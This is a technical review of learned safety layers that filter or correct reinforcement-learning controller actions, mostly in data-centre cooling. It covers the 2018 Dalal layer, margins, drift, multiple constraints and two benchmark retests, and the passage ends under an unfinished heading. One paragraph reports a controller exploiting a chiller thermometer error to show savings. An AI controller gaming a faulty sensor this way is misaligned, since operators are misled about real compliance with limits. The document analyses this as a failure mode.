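# Learned safety layers for reinforcement-learning controllers: data needs, convergence and when the assurance fails

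## What a learned safety layer does and what "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and receives a score. Engineers have applied RL to cooling plants, robots and power networks, where it can be more efficient than hand-written rules, but it does not by itself keep the equipment within its limits. A safety layer sits between the controller and the equipment, checks each proposed action, and passes, corrects or replaces it. A learned safety layer uses a model fitted to data to predict which actions are dangerous, an idea that goes back to *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). The layer protects the equipment only in situations where the model's predictions are accurate.

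### A controller for a data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL controller that ran the cooling in a commercial data centre in China. Every few minutes the controller receives the state, about 80 numbers that include the temperatures in the aisles between the server racks, the condition of the cooling units and the power the servers draw. It responds with an action, 22 numbers that set the fan speed and water-valve opening for each of 11 cooling units. A reward scores the result. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning adjusts that rule to make the total reward over the long run as large as possible. A constraint is a limit that the plant must stay within throughout. Here, the air in the cold aisles had to stay below 25°C, and the temperature reading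 is the safety signal.

An RL controller breaks such limits while it learns because it finds out what an action does by taking it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ordinary RL agent explores more or less at random and repeats undesired actions many times before it learns to avoid them. In a data centre, each of those attempts can overheat equipment and interrupt services. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) says the risk is greatest early in exploration on the real system. Training in simulation would help if the simulation were accurate, but Zhan and colleagues found server rooms exceptionally hard to simulate well, and trained on logged operating data instead.

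The obvious remedy is to subtract points for overheating. The reward of Zhan and colleagues has this form, leaving out two similar terms for the valves and the outgoing air:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\left(1 + e^{\,T_n - \rho}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the speed of fan $m$, $T_n$ the temperature at sensor $n$, $\rho$ the limit, and the $\beta$s are weights that the designer has to choose. The last term penalizes heat. The penalty for one sensor is $0.69\beta_2$ at the limit and $1.31\beta_2$ one degree above it. So if slower fans improve the rest of the reward by more than $0.62\beta_2$, running that spot one degree too hot gives a higher reward. Raising $\beta_2$ makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out, and setting it too high wastes the energy that the controller was meant to save.

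People also struggle to choose penalty values. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get these values from the people who ran two cooling plants and found it very hard. Even a well-chosen penalty affects the controller only through training, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a controller with a correct reward can fail in states unlike those it trained on.

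A more careful formulation maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost of violations within a budget. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses, this still leaves single runs unprotected. For example, a budget that averages five minutes above the limit per day permits ninety-nine days with no violations followed by one day with more than eight hours of overheating.

Penalties can work in practice. Zhan and colleagues' controller stayed within its limits throughout its trials. But in their comparison on a small test rig, under a stricter limit of 22°C, two rival learned controllers saved energy but controlled temperature poorly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that a data-centre controller that first imitated existing operation and then had its actions corrected before execution had far fewer thermal violations than one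 shaped by rewards alone. Because the first controller used both imitation and correction, the improvement can't be attributed to correction alone.

### Three ways to intervene

A layer can remove dangerous actions from a list before the controller chooses, which Krasowski and colleagues call action masking. Luo and colleagues did this with a learned model in live trials on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building, using an algorithm close to the one that cooled Google's data centres. At each step their system generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. For each one, ten neural networks forecast the energy use and the extreme values of 24 measured quantities over the next 15 minutes. The system deleted every candidate for which

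$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$$

where $\mu$ is the average forecast, $\sigma$ the disagreement among the networks, $u$ the limit and $\alpha$ a caution setting, here 1. From what remained it usually took the action with the lowest forecast energy use, with a further deduction for disagreement. The term $\alpha\sigma$ is a margin, a distance kept from the true limit to absorb prediction error, and it grows where the networks disagree.

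Projection leaves the controller free to propose anything and then moves the proposal as little as possible. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a design for data-centre control, writes it as

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a' - a \rVert_2$$

that is, the member of the safe set that lies nearest to the proposed action $a$. Suppose a model forecasts the aisle temperature as $28 - 0.04f - 0.03v$ degrees, for a fan speed $f$ and a valve opening $v$ in per cent, and the controller proposes 40 and 40. The forecast is 25.2°C, over the limit of 25. The nearest permitted action is 43.2 and 42.4, and its forecast is 25.0 exactly. That precision is also the weakness of the method. A corrected action sits right on the predicted boundary, so without a margin any forecast that is slightly too cool becomes a violation.

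The remaining option is to discard the controller's proposed action and substitute another, which Krasowski and colleagues call action replacement. The substitute can come from a failsafe controller or be drawn at random from the verified safe actions. Replacement does not try to stay close to the proposed action, but it performed best on average in their benchmarks, where all the layers used known models of the system.

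Working systems mix these. When filtering left Luo and colleagues' system with no actions to choose from, the building's old rule-based program took over. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the software in Google's data centres dropped low-confidence actions, and that a local control system checked the chosen action against its own constraints. A violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, and the on-site rules took over when an operator opted out of AI control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building cooling, concludes that a projection layer without a fallback gives no hard guarantee.

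### What fitting a model to data can establish

The models inside these layers usually come from supervised learning, where, unlike in RL, the right answers are available in advance. Each labelled example pairs an input with the outcome that followed. In Luo and colleagues' work, the input was 50 sensor readings and a 12-part action, and the labels were the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each quantity subject to a limit then reached. A month of operation gave about 10,000 examples. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, typically the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Engineers measure the loss on examples kept out of training to check whether the model generalises or has only memorised its training data.

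A safety layer needs more than a low average forecast error. If a forecast is off by 0.1°C on 9,990 of 10,000 held-out examples and by 5°C on the other ten, its mean error is only about 0.105°C. But if those ten are the hottest afternoons of the year and the forecast is too cool each time, the layer fails on the days the operator bought it for. The controller can make matters worse because it doesn't sample situations evenly. It searches for low-cost actions, which use less cooling, and when the model underestimates the heating from one of them, that action passes the filter and the controller selects it.

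Luo and colleagues had a more severe form of this problem. Their historical data came from the rule-based program, which had kept many settings constant throughout. The model reached a good loss while barely using the actions, since the state alone predicted the outcome well enough. Testing on held-out data from the same source could not reveal this. Such a model is useless as a filter because it gives nearly the same forecast for every candidate action. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with what cooling experts expected. They fixed it by cutting the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, using different subsets of inputs for different forecasts, and training only on data from the RL system's own, more varied operation, although the rule-based program had produced ten times as much. The team accepted that some of these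 changes increased the average squared error.

In one robotics comparison cited in *Physical AI*, the average error on recorded actions had a correlation of only 0.308 with success on real robots, while success in a matched simulation had a correlation of 0.924. A learned safety layer should likewise be judged by how its model behaves on the inputs that the running system produces.

"Convergence" is ambiguous in this field because two training processes are involved. The layer's training has converged when more passes through the data no longer reduce its loss. The model then fits its data about as well as it is going to, but it may still be wrong about situations the data omit. The controller's training has converged when further experience no longer improves its reward or changes its behaviour much. The layer can be fully converged while the controller still proposes valve settings absent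 from the logs. The controller can also settle on an action precisely because the layer wrongly permits it. Gamble and Gao report that the efficiency gain of Google's cooling system grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. This shows that the system got better at saving energy, but it does not measure how accurate its forecasts were near a temperature limit. Convergence also does not last in a plant that ages, since dirt builds up on heat exchangers over months and a cleaning restores them at once. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day.

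### Three grades of assurance

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, keeping within constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. Safety layers address the constraints, and the claims made about keeping within them differ greatly in strength.

The strongest meaning of "safe" is a hard guarantee, a proof that no violation occurs as long as stated assumptions hold. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the requirement as $c_k \le 0$ at every step $k$, where $c_k$ measures how far the system is beyond a limit. Luo and colleagues could guarantee 59 constraints on actions, such as the range of a temperature setting, because a program can check a number before sending it. For the 24 constraints on measured quantities,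 they could promise compliance only if the prediction model was correct. This has the form of a hard guarantee, but training on limited data cannot ensure that the model is correct. In the live trials, the system met those constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the old rules.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proven bound on the chance of violation, which Brunke and colleagues write as $\Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p$. Its strictness depends on what the probability refers to. If the guarantee is 99.9 per cent for each five-minute step, and steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day of 288 steps could be about 25 per cent. A bound derived from data also has a confidence level, which accounts for the chance that the sample was a lucky one. Both the bound and the confidence level hold only for conditions like those that produced the sample. Penalties and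 average budgets belong to a weaker level in Brunke and colleagues' scheme, at which the design only encourages the system to respect its limits.

The third grade is an observed record, with no proof. Zhan and colleagues report 2,000 hours without a violation, which is strong by the standards of the field. If violations occurred independently and at a constant rate, that record would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, rates above roughly one in 670 hours. A rate just below that would still mean about 13 violations a year. The evidence is probably weaker than this, because neighbouring hours share the same weather and server load, and because in part of the trials the RL controller ran only four or six of the room's cooling units while conventional controllers ran the others. Ruling out rare failures by waiting for them takes a long time, so engineers also search for them in simulation.

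### Conditions that every layer depends on

Whatever the grade, a safe action has to exist at the moment of intervention. A system can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one later, as when a robot is moving too fast to stop before a wall. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In the cooling plants, a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so switching one off could leave the building short of cooling with no permitted way to correct it. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to reveal this risk. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules instead of the model to choose how many chillers ran. Formal methods (shields computed from a model of the system) approve an action only if every state it can lead to also has an approved action, which is a much stronger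 check than most learned layers make.

The layer also has to recognise the safe action. Approving a dangerous action leads to a violation, and wrongly rejecting too many actions leaves the controller with none to choose from. Luo and colleagues several times found that no actions were left, in their case because constraints written by people contradicted one another.

A safety layer must also correct the action in time. One system had one minute in each five-minute cycle to choose an action from fresh readings. Even a coarse grid over the 12 parts of the action contained some 10 million combinations, so the software pruned the list to 100,000 before scoring it. Faster plants leave far less time, and where there is too little to compute a set of safe actions, Krasowski and colleagues see a failsafe controller as the only feasible option.

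Finally, the sensors have to be accurate. In one of the plants, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The RL system learned to exploit the difference by setting the chiller to 47°F, which produced supply water at 45°F and a saving that lasted only as long as the error. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit, and the model would have kept predicting 45°F until it learned from new data. A backup check that reads the same thermometer would not catch this kind of fault.

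## The 2018 safety layer: predicting one step ahead

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Gal Dalal and five colleagues at the Technion and Google DeepMind sought a controller for systems such as cooling plants and robots that would never break a limit, even early in training. Such systems often come with plenty of logs, but the logs record the choices of human operators or of control software that nobody can describe with a formula, and the usual methods for learning safely from old data needed that formula. Dalal and colleagues avoided the need for it by using only single steps, each made up of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. This is enough if the consequences of an action show up quickly, which they argued is mostly true of physical systems.

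### A forecast that is linear in the action

The layer forecasts each safety signal with

$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^\top a$$

Here $c_i(s)$ is the current value of signal $i$, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the state one step later. The function $g$ is a neural network with weights $w_i$. It takes the state and returns how much the signal changes per unit of each part of the action. Multiplying each of these numbers by its part of the action and adding the results gives the predicted change. The network can represent a complicated dependence on the state, such as a fan having more effect when the servers are busy, but for a given state the predicted change is always linear in the action.

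Training chooses the weights that minimise the squared forecast error over the set $D$ of recorded steps:

$$\min_{w_i} \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \left( c_i(s') - c_i(s) - g(s; w_i)^\top a \right)^2$$

Dalal and colleagues first tried a general network that took the state and the action together. They then had to run a numerical search for a safe action near the proposed one every time the controller acted. The search found safe actions, but it was slow and unstable because some parts of an action affected the signal far more than others. It could also stop at a local optimum, and every constraint added a penalty weight to tune. With a linear forecast, a few arithmetic operations give the exact answer.

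### The correction, worked through

The layer corrects the controller's proposal $\mu$ by projection, and the forecasts and the limits $C_i$ define the safe set:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^\top a \le C_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Take a single constraint that the proposal breaks. Moving the action at right angles to $g$ leaves the forecast unchanged, so any such movement is wasted, and the shortest correction runs straight back along $g$. It has to go just far enough to bring the forecast down to the limit. Setting $c + g^\top(\mu - \lambda g) = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

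$$a^* = \mu - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \left[ \frac{c + g^\top \mu - C}{g^\top g} \right]^+$$

The numerator is the forecast minus the limit. The plus sign turns negative values into zero, so the layer leaves a proposal alone if its forecast is within the limit. With several constraints, the layer computes a multiplier $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction for the largest. Dalal and colleagues proved that this is the exact solution if a solution exists and at most one constraint is active, meaning that it restricts the action.

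Suppose a server room is at 25.0°C and its limit is 27°C. The action sets how many steps to slow the fans and how many steps to close a water valve. The network's estimate is $g = (0.8, 0.4)$, so each fan step adds 0.8°C and each valve step adds 0.4°C. The controller, which is designed to save energy, proposes (3, 1). The forecast is 25.0 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 27.8°C, which is 0.8°C above the limit. Since $g^\top g = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8$, the multiplier is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the corrected action is (3, 1) − (0.8, 0.4) = (2.2, 0.6), with a forecast of exactly 27.0°C. The fans receive twice as much correction as the valve because each fan step has twice the effect.

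If the true sensitivities are (0.9, 0.5), the corrected action takes the room to 25.0 + 1.98 + 0.30 = 27.28°C, which violates the 27°C limit even though the layer's arithmetic is correct. If the layer enforces 26.7°C instead, the multiplier rises to 1.375 and the corrected action becomes (1.9, 0.45), which takes the room to 26.935°C.

### How large the margin has to be

The example follows a general rule. Let $e$ be the amount by which the true next value exceeds the forecast, and let the layer enforce $C - m$, where $m$ is the margin. Then

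$$c(s') = \text{forecast} + e \le C - m + e$$

and the right-hand side is at most $C$ whenever $e \le m$. A margin at least as large as the worst prediction error therefore prevents a violation on the next step, provided that some available action meets the tightened limit. In the example, the error at the final action was 0.235 degrees and the margin was 0.3. Only forecasts that are too low count here.

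Nobody knows the worst error across every state the plant can reach and every action the layer can send, because a finite test set gives only the largest error seen. If 10,000 test steps were run under exactly the same conditions as operation, the chance that the next error is larger than all of them would be about one in 10,000. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 10,000 steps in about 35 days, so on average about one error in that time would be larger than any seen in testing.

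In practice, engineers use a safety margin smaller than the worst-case error. Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, limited the contact force of a simulated robot arm that assembles parts. They calculated the force from the arm's control law instead of learning it, but the force measured at the wrist could still be higher. To keep the measured force below 5 newtons while the arm inserted a peg, they limited the calculated force to 4.216 newtons. The margin of 0.784 was the sum of the 99th percentile of the error during slow contact (0.646), the 99th percentile of the readings in free space (0.133) and an extra 0.005. The proof covers only the calculated force. The limit on the measured force depends on the calibration runs, in which 1% of slow-contact readings had an error above 0.646.

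The rule also covers only one step. The layer needs another safe action at the next step, and the one-step forecast does not ensure that one exists.

### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two sets of simulated tasks. In the Ball tasks, the controller sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target inside a unit interval or cube. In the Spaceship tasks, it sets the thrust of a craft that has to reach a fixed target between two parallel walls (Corridor) or inside a diamond formed by four walls (Arena). An episode ends in a violation if the ball leaves its interval or cube, or if the bow of the craft touches a wall. The layer enforced a limit some distance inside the real boundary.

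| Task | The action sets | Enforced gap from the boundary | Longest episode | Random data, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | Velocity, 1 number | 0.1 | 30 s | 8.3 hours |
| Ball-3D | Velocity, 3 numbers | 0.1 | 30 s | 8.3 hours |
| Spaceship-Corridor | Thrust, 2 numbers | 0.05 | 15 s | 4.2 hours |
| Spaceship-Arena | Thrust, 2 numbers | 0.05 | 45 s | 12.5 hours |

For each task, the team ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, placing the object at random at the start of each. A network with a single layer of 10 hidden units was enough to learn from these data. The team trained it once, before RL training began, and found no benefit in training it further.

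Reward shaping, which penalizes the controller for coming near the boundary, did worse than the safety layer. With each of the six penalty-zone widths tested, from 0.08 to 0.23, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks, and the results showed no clear trend. With the safety layer, there were no violations on any of the four tasks in any of 10 training runs, each from a different random seed. Controllers with the layer also learned faster, and in the Spaceship tasks they were the only ones that learned to reach the target.

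The result on learning speed is partly due to the design of the tasks. A spaceship earns its 1,000 points only at the target and has to start again whenever it touches a wall, so a controller without the layer seldom reaches the target. The controllers with the layer also benefited from data from 1,000 earlier episodes, in which nothing stopped the object from hitting the boundary. A real plant would need separate protection while this data was being collected.

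The zero-violation result is impressive but limited. Dalal and colleagues counted violations in evaluation episodes run between training episodes, and they counted them at the real boundary, so an object could cross the tighter limit enforced by the layer without adding to the total. Ten clean runs per task are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with violations in up to 26 per cent of such runs, although the rate per episode must be far lower. In the Ball tasks, the target also stayed at least 0.2 from the boundary, so a well-trained controller had no reason to go near the boundary, whereas a cooling plant is often cheapest to run right at the temperature limit. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports a harder test in which even a million random steps did not give the layer a good enough model.

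### Why a better fit gave a worse layer

Dalal and colleagues also tried generating the data by drawing one random action at the start of each episode and holding it throughout, instead of drawing a new one at every step. This lowered the network's validation error, its error on held-out examples, but made the safety layer worse. They called this counter-intuitive and concluded that how exploratory the data is matters more than a low validation error.

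They did not explain the mechanism, but the regression suggests one. If the true effect of an action is $g_*^\top a$ and the network has learned $g$, the average squared error is

$$(g - g_*)^\top \, \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \, (g - g_*)$$

The matrix in the middle, the average of $a a^\top$ over the data, describes how far the recorded actions ranged in each direction. If no recorded action had a component in some direction, the matrix is zero in that direction, and an error in $g$ along it adds nothing to the loss.

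For example, suppose the operators of the server room always closed the valve by as many steps as they slowed the fans. The true sensitivities are (0.8, 0.4), but logs of this kind determine only their sum, 1.2, however many are collected. The network could just as well learn (0.6, 0.6), which fits every logged step, including those held back for validation. If the controller then proposes (3, 1), the network forecasts 27.4°C, and the layer corrects the action to about (2.67, 0.67) to bring the forecast down to 27.0°C. The room actually reaches 27.4°C, which is 0.4 degrees above the limit, even though training has converged and the validation error is zero.

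Holding one action for a whole episode probably does something similar. The state then contains information about the action, since a ball's velocity reveals the velocity chosen for it, and the network can use that information instead of learning what the action does. Luo and colleagues had a closely related problem in their cooling plants, where the old program had kept many settings constant.

This finding is in tension with the reason for the method. Dalal and colleagues wanted to use existing logs, but they trained on uniformly random actions, which plant operators don't take, and left more realistic data to future work. Exploring on a real plant is possible. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, describes for example a data-centre controller that learned a linear model of the cooling from random actions within a safe range. But how much exploration the 2018 layer needs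 still has to be found by trial, because it has no coverage theorem like those for some layers learned from demonstrations.

### Changes that the action does not cause

If the action is zero, the forecast becomes $c(s') \approx c(s)$, which means no change. But real signals also change on their own. Suppose the room is at 26.8°C and a growing server load will add 0.5 degrees during the next step. If the controller proposes leaving the settings alone, the layer forecasts 26.8°C and approves the proposal, but the room reaches 27.3°C.

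Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this movement constraint drift. Their safety layer for robots first cancels the drift and then deals with the controller's action, which requires equations for the robot's motion. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, use a similar term, also taken from physics, in a layer that limits the tilt of a quadrotor drone. A learned layer could include one too. Adding a second network $h(s)$ to the forecast gives

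$$c(s') \approx c(s) + h(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

and the correction formula still works, with $c + h$ in place of $c$. So the closed-form solution doesn't require the omission.

The regression cannot make up for the missing drift term. If the recorded actions average zero in each state, the drift doesn't affect the estimate of $g$ and remains as error in the forecast. Otherwise, the regression attributes part of the drift to the action. For example, if a one-dimensional action is always 2 in the logs, a drift of 0.5 degrees per step raises the estimated effect per unit of action by 0.25 degrees, so the forecast is correct for an action of 2 and wrong for any other.

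This matters for the two simulated tasks, out of four, that involve a spaceship. With its engines off, the spaceship keeps coasting, but the layer predicts that its distance from the wall will stay the same. The driftless model suits the ball in the other two tasks, which more or less stops when the controller sets its velocity to zero. The enforced gap of 0.05 probably prevented the spaceship from colliding. Once the craft enters the gap, it is over the enforced limit whatever the action, and the layer commands thrust away from the wall. This works if the craft can stop in time. At speed $v$ and with a maximum deceleration $b$, stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, so doubling the speed quadruples the gap needed. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that inertia requires "reasonable slack", but gave no rule for choosing it. Bagci and colleagues made the permitted speed depend on the remaining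 distance, so that the peg in their 5-newton test could touch down at no more than about 10 millimetres per second.

Even without drift, a linear forecast is only approximate. If the signal's sensitivity to the action changes by up to $H$ for each unit of action, a forecast based on the sensitivity at zero can be wrong by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}H\lVert a \rVert^2$. With $H = 0.1$, the error can reach 0.05 degrees for an action of size 1 and 0.45 degrees for one of size 3, so a margin tested on small adjustments may be far too small for large ones. Equipment that switches on and off has no slope to learn.

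The relation between action and signal can also change after training. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software package of safe-RL methods, keeps training the linear model alongside the controller because the controller visits new states as it improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two layers built on a safety critic, a learned estimate of future danger. One layer used a fixed model of the dynamics to look one step ahead, and when the real dynamics differed from the model, its corrections could fail to bring an action into the true safe set. The other layer learned the danger of states and actions together. It did better under disturbances and changed conditions, but worse when the actions were very noisy.

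### Corrections that the equipment cannot carry out

The correction has length $(c + g^\top\mu - C)/\lVert g \rVert$, so it grows without limit as $g$ approaches zero. In the server room, an excess of 0.8 degrees required a movement of 0.9 steps. If the fans and the valve had a hundredth of their effect on temperature, the same excess would require a movement of about 90 steps.

A small $g$ can be harmless far from the safety boundary. For a mass pushed around inside a circular area, the coefficient of the action is zero at the centre, and *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) requires all such points to lie away from the boundary. A learned $g$ is not guaranteed to meet this requirement, and when the true value is small, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the room is already at 27.1°C and the controller proposes no change. The action has one component, which truly warms the room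 by 0.02 degrees per unit, but the network's estimate is −0.02. The formula gives a correction of +5 units and predicts 27.0°C, but the room warms to 27.2°C.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\delta$ to $g^\top g$ in the denominator. Cesareo and colleagues use it in the faster of their two solvers. Damping keeps the correction finite, but a single correction leaves a fraction $\delta/(g^\top g + \delta)$ of the excess uncorrected. With $\delta = 0.01$, about 1 per cent of the excess remains in the original example. If the sensitivity is a hundredth as large, 99 per cent remains.

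The 2018 projection also leaves out the limits of the equipment. Suppose a night-time noise rule requires the fans to slow by at least 2.4 steps. The layer computes (2.2, 0.6), the equipment raises the fan part to 2.4, and the forecast temperature for the resulting action is 27.16°C, which is above the limit. The action (2.4, 0.2) satisfies both the noise rule and the temperature limit, and the layer would have found it if the projection had included the noise rule.

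Bagci and colleagues include the range of each action in the projection. Each movement limit on their robot applies to a single direction, so the permitted actions form a box, and clipping the action separately in each direction gives the exact nearest permitted action. If no action satisfies every limit, the software applies the limits in a fixed order, with the action range last. That last step may undo the force correction, so the force can exceed its bound.

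Finding a solution to the optimisation doesn't guarantee that the drone stays within its limits. The exact solver of Cesareo and colleagues found a correction at every step of every test, but when the drone started far from its path, its roll reached 99.9 degrees against a limit of 60. This may be partly because their optimisation places no bounds on the torque, so it can return a torque that the motors can't produce.

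### Several limits at once

The formula applies one correction, for the constraint with the largest multiplier. In the server room, a second limit could require the air pressure under the floor to stay at or below 50 pascals. The pressure is now 49.9, and its sensitivities are (0.5, −1.5). The proposal (3, 1) leaves it at 49.9, so the pressure constraint's multiplier is zero. The temperature correction then changes the action to (2.2, 0.6), which raises the pressure to 50.1 and breaks the second limit. An action at about (2.17, 0.66) satisfies both limits, but both constraints are active there, and the 2018 formula assumes that at most one is. A safeguard that takes little computation is to recalculate every forecast with the corrected action and run a full optimisation if any forecast breaks its limit.

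Dalal and colleagues defended the assumption for an object avoiding walls, since usually only one wall is closest, and they saw no trouble in the corners. They suggested modelling the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal, and this worked about equally well in a rough test on Ball-1D. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges many constraints into one smooth one. The standard form of this function is

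$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\kappa x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the amount by which signal $i$ exceeds its limit. The result is never below the largest $x_i$ and at most $(\ln K)/\kappa$ above it, so the merged constraint is cautious. With 24 limits and $\kappa = 10$, it could give up as much as 0.32 units of usable range. Cesareo and colleagues instead try every combination that could be active. With five constraints and three torques there are only 26, few enough to check at every step.

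Vehicles that have to avoid one another routinely violate the assumption that only one constraint is active at a time. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) extended the 2018 layer to three simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding. They kept the linear model and the 10 hidden units but replaced the formula with a numerical solver that handles any number of active constraints. Under normal conditions, the agents never collided during or after training.

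They then disturbed the agents' motion at random in one experiment and started them in unsafe positions in another. In 56.7 per cent of the episodes with disturbances and 20.9 per cent of those with unsafe starts, the agents ran into situations where no action satisfied all the constraints. The solver then returned nothing and the layer could not intervene. Their remedy was to let each constraint give way by an amount $\epsilon_i$, at a heavy price:

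$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon \ge 0} \lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 + \rho \sum_i \epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + g_i^\top a \le C_i + \epsilon_i$$

With a large enough $\rho$ (1,000 in the experiments), the layer chooses the same action as before whenever a safe one exists. When none exists, it chooses an action with a small predicted violation instead of failing. Over 8,000 training episodes with disturbances, the average number of collisions was about 195,000 without a layer, 112,000 with strict constraints and 3,900 with soft constraints. With unsafe starts, the averages were about 174,000, 27,000 and 4,000, although the soft constraints also led to a noticeably lower reward there. Both versions prevented every collision under normal conditions, so a test limited to those conditions would not have shown the difference between them.

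During training, the software adds random exploration noise after the projection, so the agents carry out an action that the layer never checked. Noise $n$ shifts the forecast by $g^\top n$. In the earlier server-room example, noise of size 0.3 could add 0.27 degrees, nearly the whole margin.

### The authors' reply: a backup controller

Dalal and colleagues pointed out that real critical systems already have a backup mechanism, which removes the RL controller in borderline situations and hands the plant to a conservative program until it is well within its limits again. They did not present their own layer as the last line of defence. In their simulations, the end of an episode represents a takeover by the backup. They also suggested setting the layer's limit below the operator's real one. On this reading, the layer's purpose is to save money, because the backup wastes energy and runs less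 often when the layer's corrections are better.

This answers many of the objections, because a backup that starts when the measured temperature passes a threshold doesn't depend on $g$, the number of active constraints or what the training data covered. It does need to start early enough to stay within the limit. Suppose the temperature is rising by 0.1 degrees a minute and the backup takes ten minutes to slow the rise steadily to zero. The room warms by another 0.5 degrees in that time, so the backup has to start at 26.5°C or below to hold a limit of 27°C. The experiments show how rarely the layer would have needed a backup, but not whether a takeover would have succeeded, because none of the four tasks included a working backup.

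Google's data centres had this kind of arrangement. Besides the automatic switch to a neutral state, Gamble and Gao describe a smooth transfer between controllers to prevent sudden changes to the plant. They also deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings. It is unclear whether the AI was an RL controller, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as one, for lack of a public primary source. These protections would work the same way whether or not it was.

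## Two benchmark retests of the 2018 layer

The 2018 layer had zero violations on four simulated tasks chosen by its designers. Two other groups retested it in 2022 and 2023 on harder tasks, alongside rival methods, and violations occurred in both retests. Because the retests covered an early design, they provide little evidence about the learned layers of 2026.

### Six tasks with a yes-or-no cost

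Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, used the SafeRL-Kit software to compare the layer with four other safe-RL methods. They also trained an unconstrained controller, which maximises reward and ignores safety. Each method learned each task five times, from different random seeds. The only safety information was a cost of 1 on any step that broke a limit and 0 on every other step. The table gives the percentage of steps that broke a limit, first after training had converged and then over all of training.

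| Task | Machine and limit | Converged, no layer | Converged, with layer | Training, no layer | Training, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | Four-legged robot must not run too fast or leave its track | 95.34 | 12.73 | 62.56 | 8.00 |
| Stabilization | Cart must keep a balanced pole nearly upright and turning slowly | 12.89 | 6.98 | 20.01 | 18.27 |
| PathTracking | Quadrotor following a circle must stay inside a rectangle | 48.40 | 18.79 | 42.22 | 39.44 |
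| SafetyGym | Small robot heading for a goal must avoid eight hazards | 5.41 | 5.17 | 12.80 | 5.79 |
| PandaPush | Arm pushing a cube must avoid hitting another cube | 12.56 | 6.28 | 12.35 | 12.89 |
| SafeDriving | Car must not collide or leave the road | 3.81 | 2.59 | 6.22 | 3.96 |

On every task, the converged controllers had fewer violations with the layer than without it, but the number never came close to zero. Even on SpeedLimit, where the layer removed 87 per cent of the violations, the robot still broke a limit on one step in eight. The difference on SafetyGym is smaller than its margin of error, and five runs are too few to be sure that the layer halved violations on PandaPush. Over the whole of training, the layer made almost no difference on PathTracking or PandaPush, partly because Zhang and colleagues left it switched off for the first fifth of training while its model learned.

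Two entries in these results look doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the unconstrained rate on PathTracking is 24.20 per cent, exactly half the figure above. If the lower figure is right, the layer removed about a fifth of the violations, not three-fifths. On PandaPush, the layer's converged rate and margin of error are identical to those of another method, which may be a copying mistake.

Zhang and colleagues blamed the layer's forecast, which is linear in the action and so introduces errors too large to ignore, and its correction, which looks only one step ahead and so comes too late for dangers that take longer to develop. The earlier workshop paper on *SafeRL-Kit* gave the same explanation after a test with a simulated race car. With the layer, the car broke its speed limit on about 76 steps per episode, out of at most 500.

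### What the layer loses without a measured signal

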